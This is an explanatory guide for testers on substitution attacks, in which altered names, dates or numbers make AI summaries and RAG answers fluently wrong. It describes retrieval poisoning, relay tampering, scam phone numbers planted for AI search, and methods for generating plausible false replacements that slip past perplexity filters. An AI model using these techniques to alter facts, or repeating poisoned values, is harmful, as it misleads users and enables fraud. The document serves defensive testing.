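# Entity and number substitution attacks on AI summaries and answers

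## What the attack is and where it can happen

An entity or number substitution attack changes a name, place, date or quantity so that an AI system's summary or answer reads well and is wrong. The systems concerned run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage, and that people use to shorten documents and answer questions. Take an invented news sentence:

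"On 4 March the regulator fined Halden Bank 2.4 million euros, 12% of its 20 million profit."

Replacing "Halden Bank" with "Corven Bank" blames a different company for breaking the rules. Changing 4 March to 14 March may place the fine after a merger vote that it actually preceded. Changing 2.4 million to 4.2 million raises the penalty by 75%. All three versions read as ordinary financial news, so someone reading for grammar and tone has no reason to question them. A reader who does the arithmetic could catch the third change, because 4.2 million is 21% of 20 million and doesn't match the stated percentage, but an attacker can change the percentage too.

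A substitution replaces a named entity (a person, place, organisation or other named thing), a date or a quantity with another that fits the sentence but makes it false. If 2.4 million is changed to 4.2 million, 2.4 million is the original fact and 4.2 million is the altered fact. Replacing one bank with another, or one city with another, is a type-consistent replacement. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used edits of this kind to test a question-answering system. One edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Madrid, and another changed a distance of over 13,000 miles to over 3,000.

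### Where a summary or an answer gets its facts

A summariser writes a shorter version of a document. Every fact in the summary should come from that document, but the model also has stored knowledge (papers call it parametric knowledge), which is whatever it can answer from training alone. Some of that knowledge can end up in the summary.

A question-answering system may work only from stored knowledge or from a passage the user pastes in. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it uses passages fetched from a document collection or the web. Fasolino's system, a typical small one, turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picks the three passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It then puts those passages in the prompt (the text the model receives) with an instruction to answer only from them.

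Text in the prompt can keep a model from using its stored knowledge. Fasolino ran three controls on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 147 runs each. The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages and 77.6% with genuine retrieved passages. With three true passages on unrelated subjects, it declined to answer every time, although it had answered most of the questions correctly without passages. The run without passages used a different instruction, so the six-point gap is less reliable than the drop to zero. In a system like this, the model's stored knowledge does not compete with an altered passage. The test covered only one model under a strict instruction, on 37 distinct questions, and other models and prompts do allow stored knowledge to affect the answer.

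### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with the text it was based on, whether or not that text is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) locates conflicts between the two standards in summarisation, RAG and question answering, where supplied evidence may contradict what a model learned in training. An output that repeats a true source meets both standards, but once someone has altered the source, no output can meet both on the altered point.

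| | Output true | Output false |
|---|---|---|
| **Source true** (fine of 2.4 million) | "2.4 million": faithful and factual | "3.4 million": neither; the model's own error |
| **Source false** (altered to 4.2 million) | "2.4 million": factual, unfaithful (restoration) | "4.2 million": faithful, not factual (adoption) |

Adoption means the output states the altered fact and not the original. Restoration means the output states the original fact even though the supplied text contained only the altered one. An output can also give both values, neither, or a third value, so a scoring scheme has to allow for these cases.

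It is debatable whether restoration is a good result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat it as a fault in *Harmful Factuality*. Their example is a student essay that makes Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarise the essay puts him back in China in the Spring and Autumn period, so a teacher who reads the summary never learns of the mistake. They argue that summaries in law, medicine and research have to keep the source's errors. For someone worried about substitution, the same output means the attack failed. Which view applies depends on whether the user wanted to know the actual size of a fine, for example, or what the document says it is. A tester should record restoration separately and decide afterwards how to count it. Restoration also requires the model to know the original fact. Models know about Confucius, but few will know about last week's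 fine on a small bank, so they will have no knowledge that contradicts the altered document.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two standards into symbols. Break an answer into separate claims, write c for a claim and R for the reference text that the tester compares it with. Then:

- the answer is unfaithful if it contains any c with R ⊭ c, that is, a claim that R does not support;
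- the answer is factually wrong if it contains any c with R ⊨ ¬c, that is, a claim that R contradicts, or any specific claim (a name, date or number) that is false.

The definitions normally differ on harmless additions, so a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks is unfaithful but not wrong. A substitution test creates a different problem because the second definition assumes R is true. That is reasonable when R is the answer key of a published question set. But if R is the altered document, "4.2 million" counts as wrong because it is false, and "2.4 million" counts as wrong because it contradicts R. A tester therefore needs two references, the altered text for faithfulness and the original for factuality.

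### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can change and must avoid. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, publishes a widely used vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. In its terms, a substitution is an integrity violation, which means the attacker makes the system produce output that serves the attacker's purpose, rather than disabling the system or extracting private data.

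*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) separates targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer will do. A rival who wants the fine attributed to Corven Bank has a targeted goal, while someone trying to discredit a news summariser does not care which figure it gets wrong. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes attackers who know in advance the exact questions whose answers they want to corrupt from those who want to affect whatever people later ask about a subject. To measure the second kind of attack, a tester must look at results across many questions.

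NIST lists four kinds of attacker access: control of training data, control of the model, control of resources (documents or web pages that the system reads while running) and query access (the ability to send the system questions). An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), through grey-box to black-box, where they know almost nothing about how it works. Substitution requires unusually little access or knowledge. Someone who edits a press release can do it without knowing which model will summarise it, as long as they guess which facts the summary will keep.

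The attacker is limited mostly by the need to stay unnoticed. Edits should be few, because each one is another chance for somebody to recognise a mistake. The text has to stay fluent, and the new values have to be plausible, because nobody will believe a fine of 2.4 billion on a profit of 20 million. Li and colleagues impose similar rules when they generate altered texts for their tests. They require a replacement of the same type, with similar length and capitalisation, and they exclude synonyms because a synonym would leave the sentence true.

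### Points of attack

The simplest target is the document the user supplies. An attacker who writes that file, email or web page, or can edit it before the user submits it, needs no other access, and the summariser then works exactly as designed.

An attacker can interfere with retrieved passages at two points. The first is before retrieval, when the attacker puts a false text, called a planted passage, where a retrieval system may fetch it. This is a form of poisoning, the general word for placing false or malicious material in a training set or document collection. The attacker must be able to publish on the web or add to the collection, and the passage must match people's questions well enough for the system to select it. Xu and colleagues stress that such an attacker never has to touch the model or the prompt that the user sees, and 42 of the 64 attack studies they collected begin at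 this point. Fasolino's attacker acts later, rewriting passages after the system has selected them and before it assembles the prompt, for instance through a compromised cache or a document store edited in place. This attacker doesn't have to get a passage selected but usually needs access to the operator's own systems, which is much harder to get than the ability to publish a web page.

An attacker can also change a model's stored knowledge by tampering with its training data or weights. NIST notes that publishers of training sets may distribute a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys some of the listed domains can replace the pages before developers download them. To change weights directly, an attacker needs an openly released model or a service that lets customers train one further, and must then get other people to use the altered copy. One suitable method is knowledge editing,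 which changes the weights so that the model gives a different answer about a chosen fact. Fasolino's controls suggest that false stored facts will matter most when the model answers without a supplied document, since his model stopped using its stored knowledge once the instruction confined it to supplied text.

The remaining target is text in transit, where the attacker alters neither the source nor the model. The attacker needs to run or compromise something that traffic passes through, such as a proxy or a browser extension. This can happen on three stretches of the route.

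The first place an attack can happen is between a website and an AI agent, a program that browses and acts on a user's behalf. Zhao and Cui (2026), in *ClawTrap*, built a tool that rewrites web pages in transit. They fed agents a forged page and asked what was on the BBC's site. GPT-5-mini summarised the forged headlines as news. GPT-5.4 replied that this was not the normal live BBC homepage and suggested that somebody might be intercepting the traffic. I don't take much comfort from GPT-5.4's reply. The tool can change single facts and prices, but the two demonstrations used a whole forged page and a fake warning, both far easier to notice than one altered figure on a genuine page.

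An attacker can edit the question on its way from the user to the model. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediary who places a false statement before the question. In one example, the question asks who won a Nobel prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes. The added statement credits Marie Curie with the prize, and the model names her instead of Barbara McClintock. The researchers say they chose to attack the query rather than the response because companies often check a cryptographic signature on the response but not on the query, so the false answer arrives with a valid signature.

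The answer is not always as well protected on its way back to the user. Many people reach models through relays, third-party services that forward requests to a model provider, often at a lower price. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that providers attach no signature that a user's software could use to check whether a relay has changed the response. Encryption does not prevent such changes, because it protects each connection separately and the relay has to decrypt the text to pass it on. The relay can therefore edit the question, any document sent with it, and the answer.

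Two studies have measured injection by relays, but their figures are weak evidence about whether relays change facts. Liu and colleagues, cited by Luo and colleagues, examined 428 relays and caught nine injecting code into responses. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. It screened answers about code and software set-up for harmful packages, commands and destinations, and a wrong sum in a news summary would pass that screen. It also compared relays' answers to knowledge questions with the official service's, and in the first round nine of the 20 relays differed enough to be flagged. The comparison cannot establish the cause, because a relay that quietly uses a cheaper model would produce the same result.

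### Other attacks on text, and ordinary errors

A substitution changes the meaning of a text but leaves the software that processes it working normally. Most research on attacking language software studies nearly the opposite kind of attack, which *Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes as a small change to characters, words or whole sentences that keeps the meaning but disrupts the software.

Character-level edits, such as typos, look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible characters, can do great damage. When Khan and P inserted an invisible space after every character in texts for Laya, an open model that chooses among named options, one version of the model lost 72% of its right answers. But a reader can see typos, and a program that lists the characters in a file will find the invisible ones. Injected instructions, which are sentences that tell the model what to answer, also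 look out of place in a bank's press release, whereas a substituted figure such as "4.2 million" does not.

Nonsense trigger strings are even easier to catch. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) covers strings that can flip a model's prediction when an attacker appends them to any input, for example from positive to negative in a program that rates the mood of a text. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes one defence, a perplexity filter. A language model estimates how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) is given those before it, and the filter averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities and rejects any text whose average is too high. Gibberish raises the average sharply. Swapping 2.4 for 4.2 in a sentence about a fine changes only a term or two, and neither number is surprising there, so the average barely moves.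 Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that fluent false passages that fit the collection get past RAG defences that look for anomalies. Trigger research has also moved towards fluent wording, so this advantage is not unique to substitution.

Human readers are a weaker safeguard than one might hope. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts experiments by Erickson and Mattson in which people answered questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the Ark. The participants knew the story and had been warned that some questions might be distorted, yet they answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. That rate fell to 26.5% when the name was moved to the front of the sentence and people were asked to answer "true" or "false". Someone reading about Halden Bank has no such prior knowledge to check the text against.

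Models also get names and numbers wrong without an attacker. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a model that said 19 EU states use the euro when the annotators' answer was 20, and an output that conflicted with a source reporting three deaths. NIST excludes this kind of inaccuracy from the study of attacks. But an attack and an ordinary error can produce the same wrong number, so a tester can attribute it to the substitution only after running the unaltered text through the same system and measuring how often the error still occurs.

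## Deciding which facts to test first

A one-page summary can contain thirty names, dates and amounts. Testing one of them means writing an altered version, running it and the original through the system several times, and reading the results. Few testers can do that for every fact, so they have to choose which to test first. The order should depend on how much harm follows if somebody acts on the false value, what an attacker gains, how hard the change is to notice, and how few independent sources give the true value.

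A simple way to rank facts is to score each from 1 to 3 on all four points, with 3 as the worst case, and combine the scores:

priority = harm × (gain + difficulty of noticing + scarcity of sources)

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | a wrong belief | lost money or a penalty | injury, or a loss nobody can undo |
| **Gain** | mischief only | helps someone with a particular interest | brings the attacker money directly |
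| **Difficulty of noticing** | clashes with the text or common knowledge | the reader could compare it with something at hand | looks exactly as likely as the true value |
| **Scarcity of sources** | many sources | two or three | one or none |

The result runs from 3 to 27. Harm multiplies the sum of the other scores because a falsehood that hurts nobody can wait, however easy it is to plant. The other scores are added so that a low score on one doesn't cancel the rest. Gain is a poor guide by itself, since some people plant falsehoods with no prospect of profit. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes groups that plant them as sabotage and once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

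A source should count only if the organisation behind it maintains the value and has a reason to correct mistakes. Ten directories that copied a phone number from one another count as no more than one source. Nobody has validated this scale, and two people scoring the same list will disagree about parts of it, so a difference of a point or two means little.

### Fake customer-service numbers

Customer-service phone numbers score high on this scale, and scammers have been planting false ones for more than a year. A scammer publishes a number under an airline's or bank's name in places where an AI system may find it. A customer asks the system how to reach the company, gets the scammer's number and calls it. The person who answers offers to help and asks for card details.

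Complaints were public by August 2025. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an incident database entry, mentions financial losses and unauthorised charges among people who trusted AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) adds that scammers exploited OpenAI's systems in the same way.

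In December 2025 the security company Aurascape (2025) described the practice as an organised campaign, which it believed was the first of its kind outside a laboratory. The attackers placed text containing their numbers on compromised government and university sites, on popular blogs and on YouTube, rather than trying to trick the model with hidden instructions. AI systems then recommended the numbers as official. Gizmodo lists Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, an AI search service, among the affected products.

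The largest count comes from *Dark Sourcery*, a September 2026 study by the security firm Vigilance Security. According to the Israeli business paper Globes, the researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on government and academic sites and on social networks. The researchers also called some of the numbers, according to *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, a report by the Serbian news outlet Kurir. The people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to card details.

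IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* points out that the figure of 374 is the firm's own count and not an independent census. It is also a count of brands that scammers target, so it doesn't show for how many of them a chatbot actually gives out the false number, or how often.

### Why a university page ends up answering for an airline

In The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026), Michelle Couch-Friedman, who takes up travellers' complaints for a travel site, traced several false phone numbers to their source pages. When she searched for "Swiss Air", Google's AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, sent her to a scam call centre and cited a hacked page at the University of California, Merced. Another search about Swiss flights produced a false "escalation line" from a fertility clinic's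 hacked website. When asked about changing a Royal Caribbean cruise, AI Mode gave the real number alongside a scam number from a PDF that scammers had uploaded to the site of a US federal health technology office.

Rutgers University turned up so often in Couch-Friedman's airline searches that she contacted its staff, who found and deleted the fraudulent files. Scammers had uploaded hundreds of articles there. She believes they prefer .edu and .gov addresses because Google's ranking gives those sites more weight. Even after the files are deleted, the numbers can stay in search results for days or weeks, and Globes reports that archived copies keep supplying them to AI systems.

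These cases show why a tester shouldn't count web pages when scoring how scarce sources are. An airline's true number comes from one organisation, but a scammer can quickly put a false one on many pages. Dan Lasker, one of the *Dark Sourcery* researchers, told Globes that people trust a number completely when an AI system presents it as fact and several sources seem to confirm it. Models may repeat false claims with even less support. In a test that ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports, six of nine models recommended an invented company in at least 94% of runs.

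Some companies have no support phone number. Particle.news' *Google's AI Search Surfaced Scam Support Numbers, Prompting Company Action* mentions a customer of Swiggy, an Indian delivery service, who lost more than $3,400 after calling a number that Google showed. Swiggy offers support only by chat. A test set should include questions about values that don't exist, because the search results then contain no correct value to compete with a false one.

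### Losses, and what remains unknown

The individual losses on record are in the thousands of dollars. Couch-Friedman's main case is Marcia Hannon, who was trying to change a connecting flight on Swiss for a group of six elderly travellers. The phone number on their tickets didn't work, and after an hour she had made no progress in the airline's chat queue. She found a number through Google, called it, and signed an emailed card authorisation form with the Swiss logo on it. American Express then alerted her to a $4,500 charge from an unrelated online marketplace, which it had flagged as suspicious and not approved. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google's AI Search Results To Target Travelers* dates the incident to July 2026. Hannon remembers only that Google presented the number as the airline's, so it may have come from an ordinary search result rather than an AI answer.

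Kurir reports that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages with false contacts, login links and software updates, but that the campaign's full extent and the number of victims are unknown. Couch-Friedman hears from people who noticed the fraud and complained, which probably leaves out many others.

These attacks also differ from a substitution in a document. In most of them, the scammer leaves the company's own page unchanged and adds a false number somewhere else. Even the hacked university sites mostly gained new files, and nobody is reported to have edited a true number on them. The campaigns are good evidence that attackers want false facts in AI answers and can get them there, but much weaker evidence of what a summariser does with a genuine press release in which someone has changed one digit.

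Ordinary errors also seem common with phone numbers, so a tester has to rule them out before blaming a planted page. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions about brands to seven models, and only 64% of the results matched the brand's customer service page. Third-party sites, where numbers can be outdated, made up 59% of the cited sources. The 36% in the title is hard to interpret because the least accurate model supposedly scored 68%. That is above the overall 64%, so the two figures must use different bases.

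### How Google, OpenAI and the targeted companies responded

The *Dark Sourcery* researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was out of scope for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people who report security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as not reproducible, since a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Globes presents both replies as refusals to take responsibility. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), which draws on another Israeli outlet, describes the same replies and notes the researchers' point that nobody had hacked the models. Most of the targeted companies that the researchers contacted also said it wasn't their problem, because nobody had breached their systems.

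In its reply, Google settled which team handles the report but not whether the answers are dangerous. OpenAI's objection is more useful to a tester because it identifies a real difficulty. If a false number appears in 5% of answers, someone who asks twice has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.95 × 0.95). On a popular chatbot, that number would still reach a great many people. A screenshot proves that the answer can occur, but a tester who wants a company to act should ask the same question many times and report how often the false number appears.

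Google was working to remove unreliable entries from AI Overviews, according to Tech Edition (2025). In a statement carried by ITZine's Russian report *Google вывел мошеннические номера в результатах поиска*, Google described its anti-spam protections as effective at keeping scammers out of AI Overviews and said that it shows official support numbers where possible. It responded to Couch-Friedman's October 2026 investigation by saying "we're continuing to roll out updates that make our spam-fighting systems even stronger", as quoted by Travel Noire. Couch-Friedman was still finding scam numbers that month, so the defences let some through. Because Google's statements contain no figures, an outsider can't tell whether the defences stop 50% of scam numbers or 99.9%.

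Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, argues in Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) that AI Overviews shouldn't appear at all where a wrong answer is likely to be dangerous. A company that followed this advice would need to rank facts by the harm a wrong answer could cause, much as a tester does.

### How often people check

Couch-Friedman thought anyone who opened the PDF on the federal site would recognise it as spam. The scam therefore depends on people not opening the PDF, and the best evidence suggests they rarely open it.

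Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and about 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an Overview was present and 15% when it wasn't. They were also more likely to stop browsing when an Overview was present (26% against 16%).

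The 1% is a share of visits rather than people, and it leaves out other ways of checking, such as typing in the airline's web address. Many searches also aren't worth checking. The researchers collected the search pages in April, up to six weeks after the visits, and recorded at most three cited sources per page, so they may have missed some clicks. But even if the true figure were several times higher, users would still not check the vast majority of Overviews against the sources they cite.

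People appear more careful in surveys than in the browsing data. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About 75% of those who answered the question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. This is compatible with the browsing data, because someone who checks one answer in fifty belongs to the 75%. The international survey in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) is harder to reconcile with that data. A third of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click the links, which should produce a click rate far above 1%. The countries covered differ, but many people probably overestimate how often they click.

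In experiments, where participants have a task and know they are being studied, checking is more common but still patchy. The user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded the most activity on ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions and were free to consult outside sources. 82 participants did so for every question, and 63 never did. If people behave this way outside the laboratory, the same readers will repeatedly miss false numbers.

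The widely repeated statistic that 92% of users accept AI answers as fact without verifying them should be avoided. Globes opens its article with it but names no study. The closest match is a survey in *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025), written for the marketing site Exploding Topics, in which 7.71% of about 1,000 US web users said they always follow the links in AI Overviews. The other 92% includes people who follow the links usually or sometimes, so if this survey is the origin, the press has changed the figure's meaning. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* seems to make the same mistake in reverse when it claims that just 8% of people double-check facts in AI search answers.

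### Scoring five facts

The scores below are for a general question-answering system that the public uses.

| Fact | Harm | Gain | Difficulty of noticing | Scarcity of sources | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airline's customer-service number | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| The standard adult dose of a common medicine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| The amount due on a supplier's invoice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
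| The deadline for an annual tax return | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| The date of a historical treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The phone number comes first because it scores 3 on everything except harm. Nobody can tell a wrong number by looking at it, only the airline maintains the right one, and every call connects a potential victim directly to the scammer. A false number also gets around some existing protections. Swedish phone operators have had to block scam calls from hijacked numbers since August 2026, but Dagens PS's *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer* points out that this doesn't help when the victim makes the call.

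A wrong dose can kill, but an attacker would rarely profit from changing it, and the correct figure is usually available in the packet leaflet and from regulators, pharmacists and medical publishers. The invoice amount has the same total score as the dose. Raising the amount helps only the supplier, so an outside thief would do better to change the bank account number, which a tester should score separately. The amount can also be checked against the customer's purchase order. When two facts have equal totals, the one with the higher harm score should be tested first, so the dose comes before the invoice amount.

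A false tax deadline can lead to a penalty, but few people would gain from it, and accountants, newspapers and the tax authority all publish the right date. The treaty date comes last because getting it wrong rarely leads anyone to do anything. Readers may well miss the error, though, just as some people missed the swapped name in the question about the Ark.

These totals can change greatly with the system. Suppose the dose is for one patient, in a hospital letter that a model summarises for the family doctor. Scarcity rises to 3 because only the hospital has the true figure, and difficulty of noticing rises to 3 because 15 mg looks as plausible as 5 mg. The total becomes 3 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 21, higher than the total for the phone number. The total for an appeal deadline in a single court case also rises, to 3 × (2 + 2 + 2) = 18, because a missed appeal may be impossible to recover and the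 other side benefits. A tester should therefore score the facts a particular system reports, in the documents it handles, rather than rely on a general list.

Testers should also raise the score for difficulty of noticing if their users often rely on AI answers instead of professional advice, because a professional might have caught a wrong dose, amount or deadline. In a September 2025 survey of 2,092 AI search users by the UK consumer group Which?, 19% said they often or always use AI search instead of advice from a healthcare professional. The figures were 17% for financial advice and 13% for legal advice. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, they were 30%, 28% and 22%.

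One can fairly object to a ranking that puts a potentially fatal dose below a phone number. The dose's total is lower mainly because of its score for gain, which is the hardest of the four scores to estimate because it requires guessing what unknown attackers want. Models also get doses wrong without an attacker. Any fact with a harm score of 3 should therefore go into the first round of tests whatever its total, and the formula can then set the order of the rest.

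## Generating replacement names, numbers and dates

After ranking the facts by priority, a tester needs a false value for each one. If the altered text looks odd, the model may reject it for that reason, and the test will underestimate what a careful attacker could do. If the replacement happens to be true, the test will count correct answers as successful attacks.

Researchers developed most of the methods below for other purposes, such as training fact-checking models or measuring how much a model relies on a document rather than its stored knowledge. With some adjustments, the methods also work for substitution tests.

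### Swapping values within one document

The simplest way to get a false value is to take it from the document itself. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used this method to create training examples for FactCC, a model that checks summaries against their sources. Their program took a random sentence from a news article and ran a named-entity recogniser, software that finds names, dates and quantities and labels them by type. It then swapped one entity for a different one from the same article. The program replaced names of people, places and institutions only with other such names, and dates and other numbers only with other dates or numbers.

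One swap turned a $12.6 million lien into a $3.45 million lien, which reads naturally. Another turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", because people and cities were in the same group. Dates and sums of money also shared a group, so the same rule could replace the amount of Halden Bank's fine with "4 March". Separate groups for people, cities, dates and sums of money would prevent both mistakes.

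Same-document swaps need no outside list, and the new value always suits the subject. They also resemble the errors summarisers make without an attacker, since Kryściński and colleagues found that most of those involve wrong names, numbers or pronouns. But the researchers changed a sentence taken from the article, whereas a substitution test changes the article itself, which makes scoring harder. Suppose the tester replaces the fine of 2.4 million with the profit figure, 20 million. The document now gives 20 million twice, falsely as the fine and correctly as the profit. A simple text search can find "20 million" in the summary but can't show whether it refers to the fine or the profit. The method therefore works best in small tests where a person reads every output, for example to see whether a model confuses the buyer and the seller in a contract.

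### Drawing a replacement from a list

Values from outside the document avoid this problem, but they have to be of the right type. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation improves Factuality of Abstractive Summarization*, Rajagopal, Shakeri and colleagues (2022) replaced the name Philip in a summary with a random entity and got "US Chamber of Commerce, a bus driver was seriously hurt". A replacement from the same category gave the plausible "Norton, a bus driver".

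Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested several kinds of replacement in passages from Natural Questions, a set of search questions with passages that answer them. Graders judged whether each replacement was grammatical in its passage and highlighted the words that answered the question, so that the researchers could see whether readers arrived at the new answer.

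| Replacement | Grammatical | Graders found the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the same thing | 86% | 80% |
| Same type, chosen by popularity | 98% | 87% |
| Same type, from other answers in the question set | 84% | 82% |
| Different type | 16% | not measured |
| None (original passage) | 98% | 91% |

Each row is based on only 80 to 100 examples, so the difference between 82% and 87% could be chance, but the difference between 16% and 84% is too large to be. Graders missed the intended answer in 9% of the unaltered passages, so some failures in the other rows come from unclear questions rather than bad replacements.

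The popularity method takes replacements from Wikidata, a public database of things and their names, and measures popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, so a tester can compare famous replacements with obscure ones. In a passage about who guards the gates of heaven, for example, John Wayne could replace Saint Peter. Replacing Saint Peter with another of his names, such as Simon Peter, serves as a control because the passage stays true. If a system also fails on that version, the new wording, rather than the false fact, may be causing the failure.

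### The Faithfulness-QA procedure

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, describe a complete procedure for making same-type replacements in bulk. They wanted training data for models that should follow the supplied text, and they started from two public question sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Build a bank of entities.** The recogniser spaCy went through 19,035 SQuAD passages and collected entities of eight types. After dropping any shorter than 2 characters or longer than 100, Ju and colleagues had 76,953 different entries. Organisations (25,378) and people (20,292) make up more than half, while events number only 1,439.
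2. **Find the answer in the passage.** The program looks for an entity identical to the answer, ignoring capitals. If there is none, it accepts an entity that contains the answer or is contained in it, provided they share at least three characters. As a last resort, it takes an entity that overlaps the answer's position in the passage by at least half.
3. **Draw a replacement.** The new entity must have the same type and a length between 0.3 and 3 times that of the original. The program tries up to five times.
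4. **Replace every occurrence** of the original in the passage, again ignoring capitals.
5. **Apply six checks.** The new entity must appear in the altered passage, must not have appeared in the original passage, and must have at least two characters. The passage must have changed and must contain at least 50 characters. The original entity must have occurred no more than ten times.

The program produced 99,094 usable items from 174,640 question-and-passage pairs (56.7%). Most rejections happened before it replaced anything. Of the 75,546 rejected pairs, 64% had an answer that matched no entity, often because it was a descriptive phrase or a common noun. Another 17.6% had no passage.

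A further 16% failed with the label "no replacement in bank". The label is misleading, because the bank has well over a thousand entries for every type and the program gives up after five draws. Allowing 50 draws would probably save many of these items. The checks for a replacement already in the passage and for too many occurrences removed only 395 items in total.

At the same success rate, a tester who wants 200 altered documents would need to start with about 350. The rate should be higher for a tester who starts from a list of names, dates and amounts, because fewer entities will fail to match. The rule that the new entity must be absent from the original passage is worth copying in any test. The new value can then appear in the altered document only where the tester put it, which removes the ambiguity of the two 20 millions.

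### How a bad replacement passes every check

One TriviaQA question asks which city the actor David Soul comes from. Ju and colleagues' program replaced Chicago with Amritsar, a city in India. The altered passage gives Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions "the Amritsar White Sox".

This item passes all six checks. Both names are places of similar length, Amritsar wasn't in the original passage, and the passage is long enough. But anyone who knows a little about baseball will immediately see an error, because the program replaced "Chicago" wherever it occurred, including inside the name of a team, which is a separate entity. It also left "Illinois" beside "Amritsar", which isn't in Illinois. Both replacements are grammatical, so a grammar checker wouldn't catch these errors either.

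Ju and colleagues audited a random sample of 200 items, and all of them passed. The audit checked whether the new entity was present, the original was gone, the passage had changed, and its length was still similar. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the procedure had already ensured that the new entity was present and the passage had changed, and replacing every occurrence of the original should remove it. As they acknowledge, the audit did not measure whether the text reads naturally.

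The sample also came entirely from SQuAD, while the Amritsar example came from TriviaQA. Another TriviaQA example in the paper lists Sri Lanka as the new answer to a question about the rufiyaa, but the passage beside it still calls the rufiyaa the currency of the Maldives. This may be a printing mistake or a failed replacement. Anyone reusing the dataset should first search each altered passage for the original answer.

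More specific types would prevent some of these errors. Replacing a US city with another in the same state keeps "Illinois" correct, although "the Peoria White Sox" would still look wrong. Dates need even more care, because spaCy gives the same label to "4 March", "the 1980s" and "two years". Swapping one for another could produce "On two years the regulator fined Halden Bank".

### Searching near the original

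A replacement is often more convincing if it is closely related to the original. One way to measure this is with embeddings, which represent each word or name as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists.

Li and colleagues use embeddings in a method they call Gaussian Embedding Perturbation. BERT, an older language model, turns the original entity into a list v of d numbers. For an entity made of several tokens, the method averages their lists. It then adds random noise:

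v̂ = v + α·δ, with δ ~ N(0, I)

Each of the d numbers in δ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α sets the noise level. The replacement ê is the token in BERT's vocabulary V whose embedding points in the direction closest to v̂:

ê = argmax over w ∈ V of cos(v̂, Embed(w))

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The noise has a typical length of α√d. In the base version of BERT, where d is 768, that is about 2.8 at α = 0.1 and 8.3 at α = 0.3. Li and colleagues used values of α from 0.1 to 0.3, with 0.1 as the default. They suggest that "Einstein" might become "Bohr", another theoretical physicist, at 0.1 and "Neumann", who worked in related fields, at 0.3.

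The method lets a tester adjust how much the replacement differs from the original, but it always returns a single token, so "Halden Bank" would become one word. The formula also doesn't guarantee a replacement of the right type, or exclude synonyms and the original word. Li and colleagues remove word fragments and very short words from the vocabulary, but a tester still has to check the type and meaning of every result. The method is most useful for surnames, countries and other names that are usually one word.

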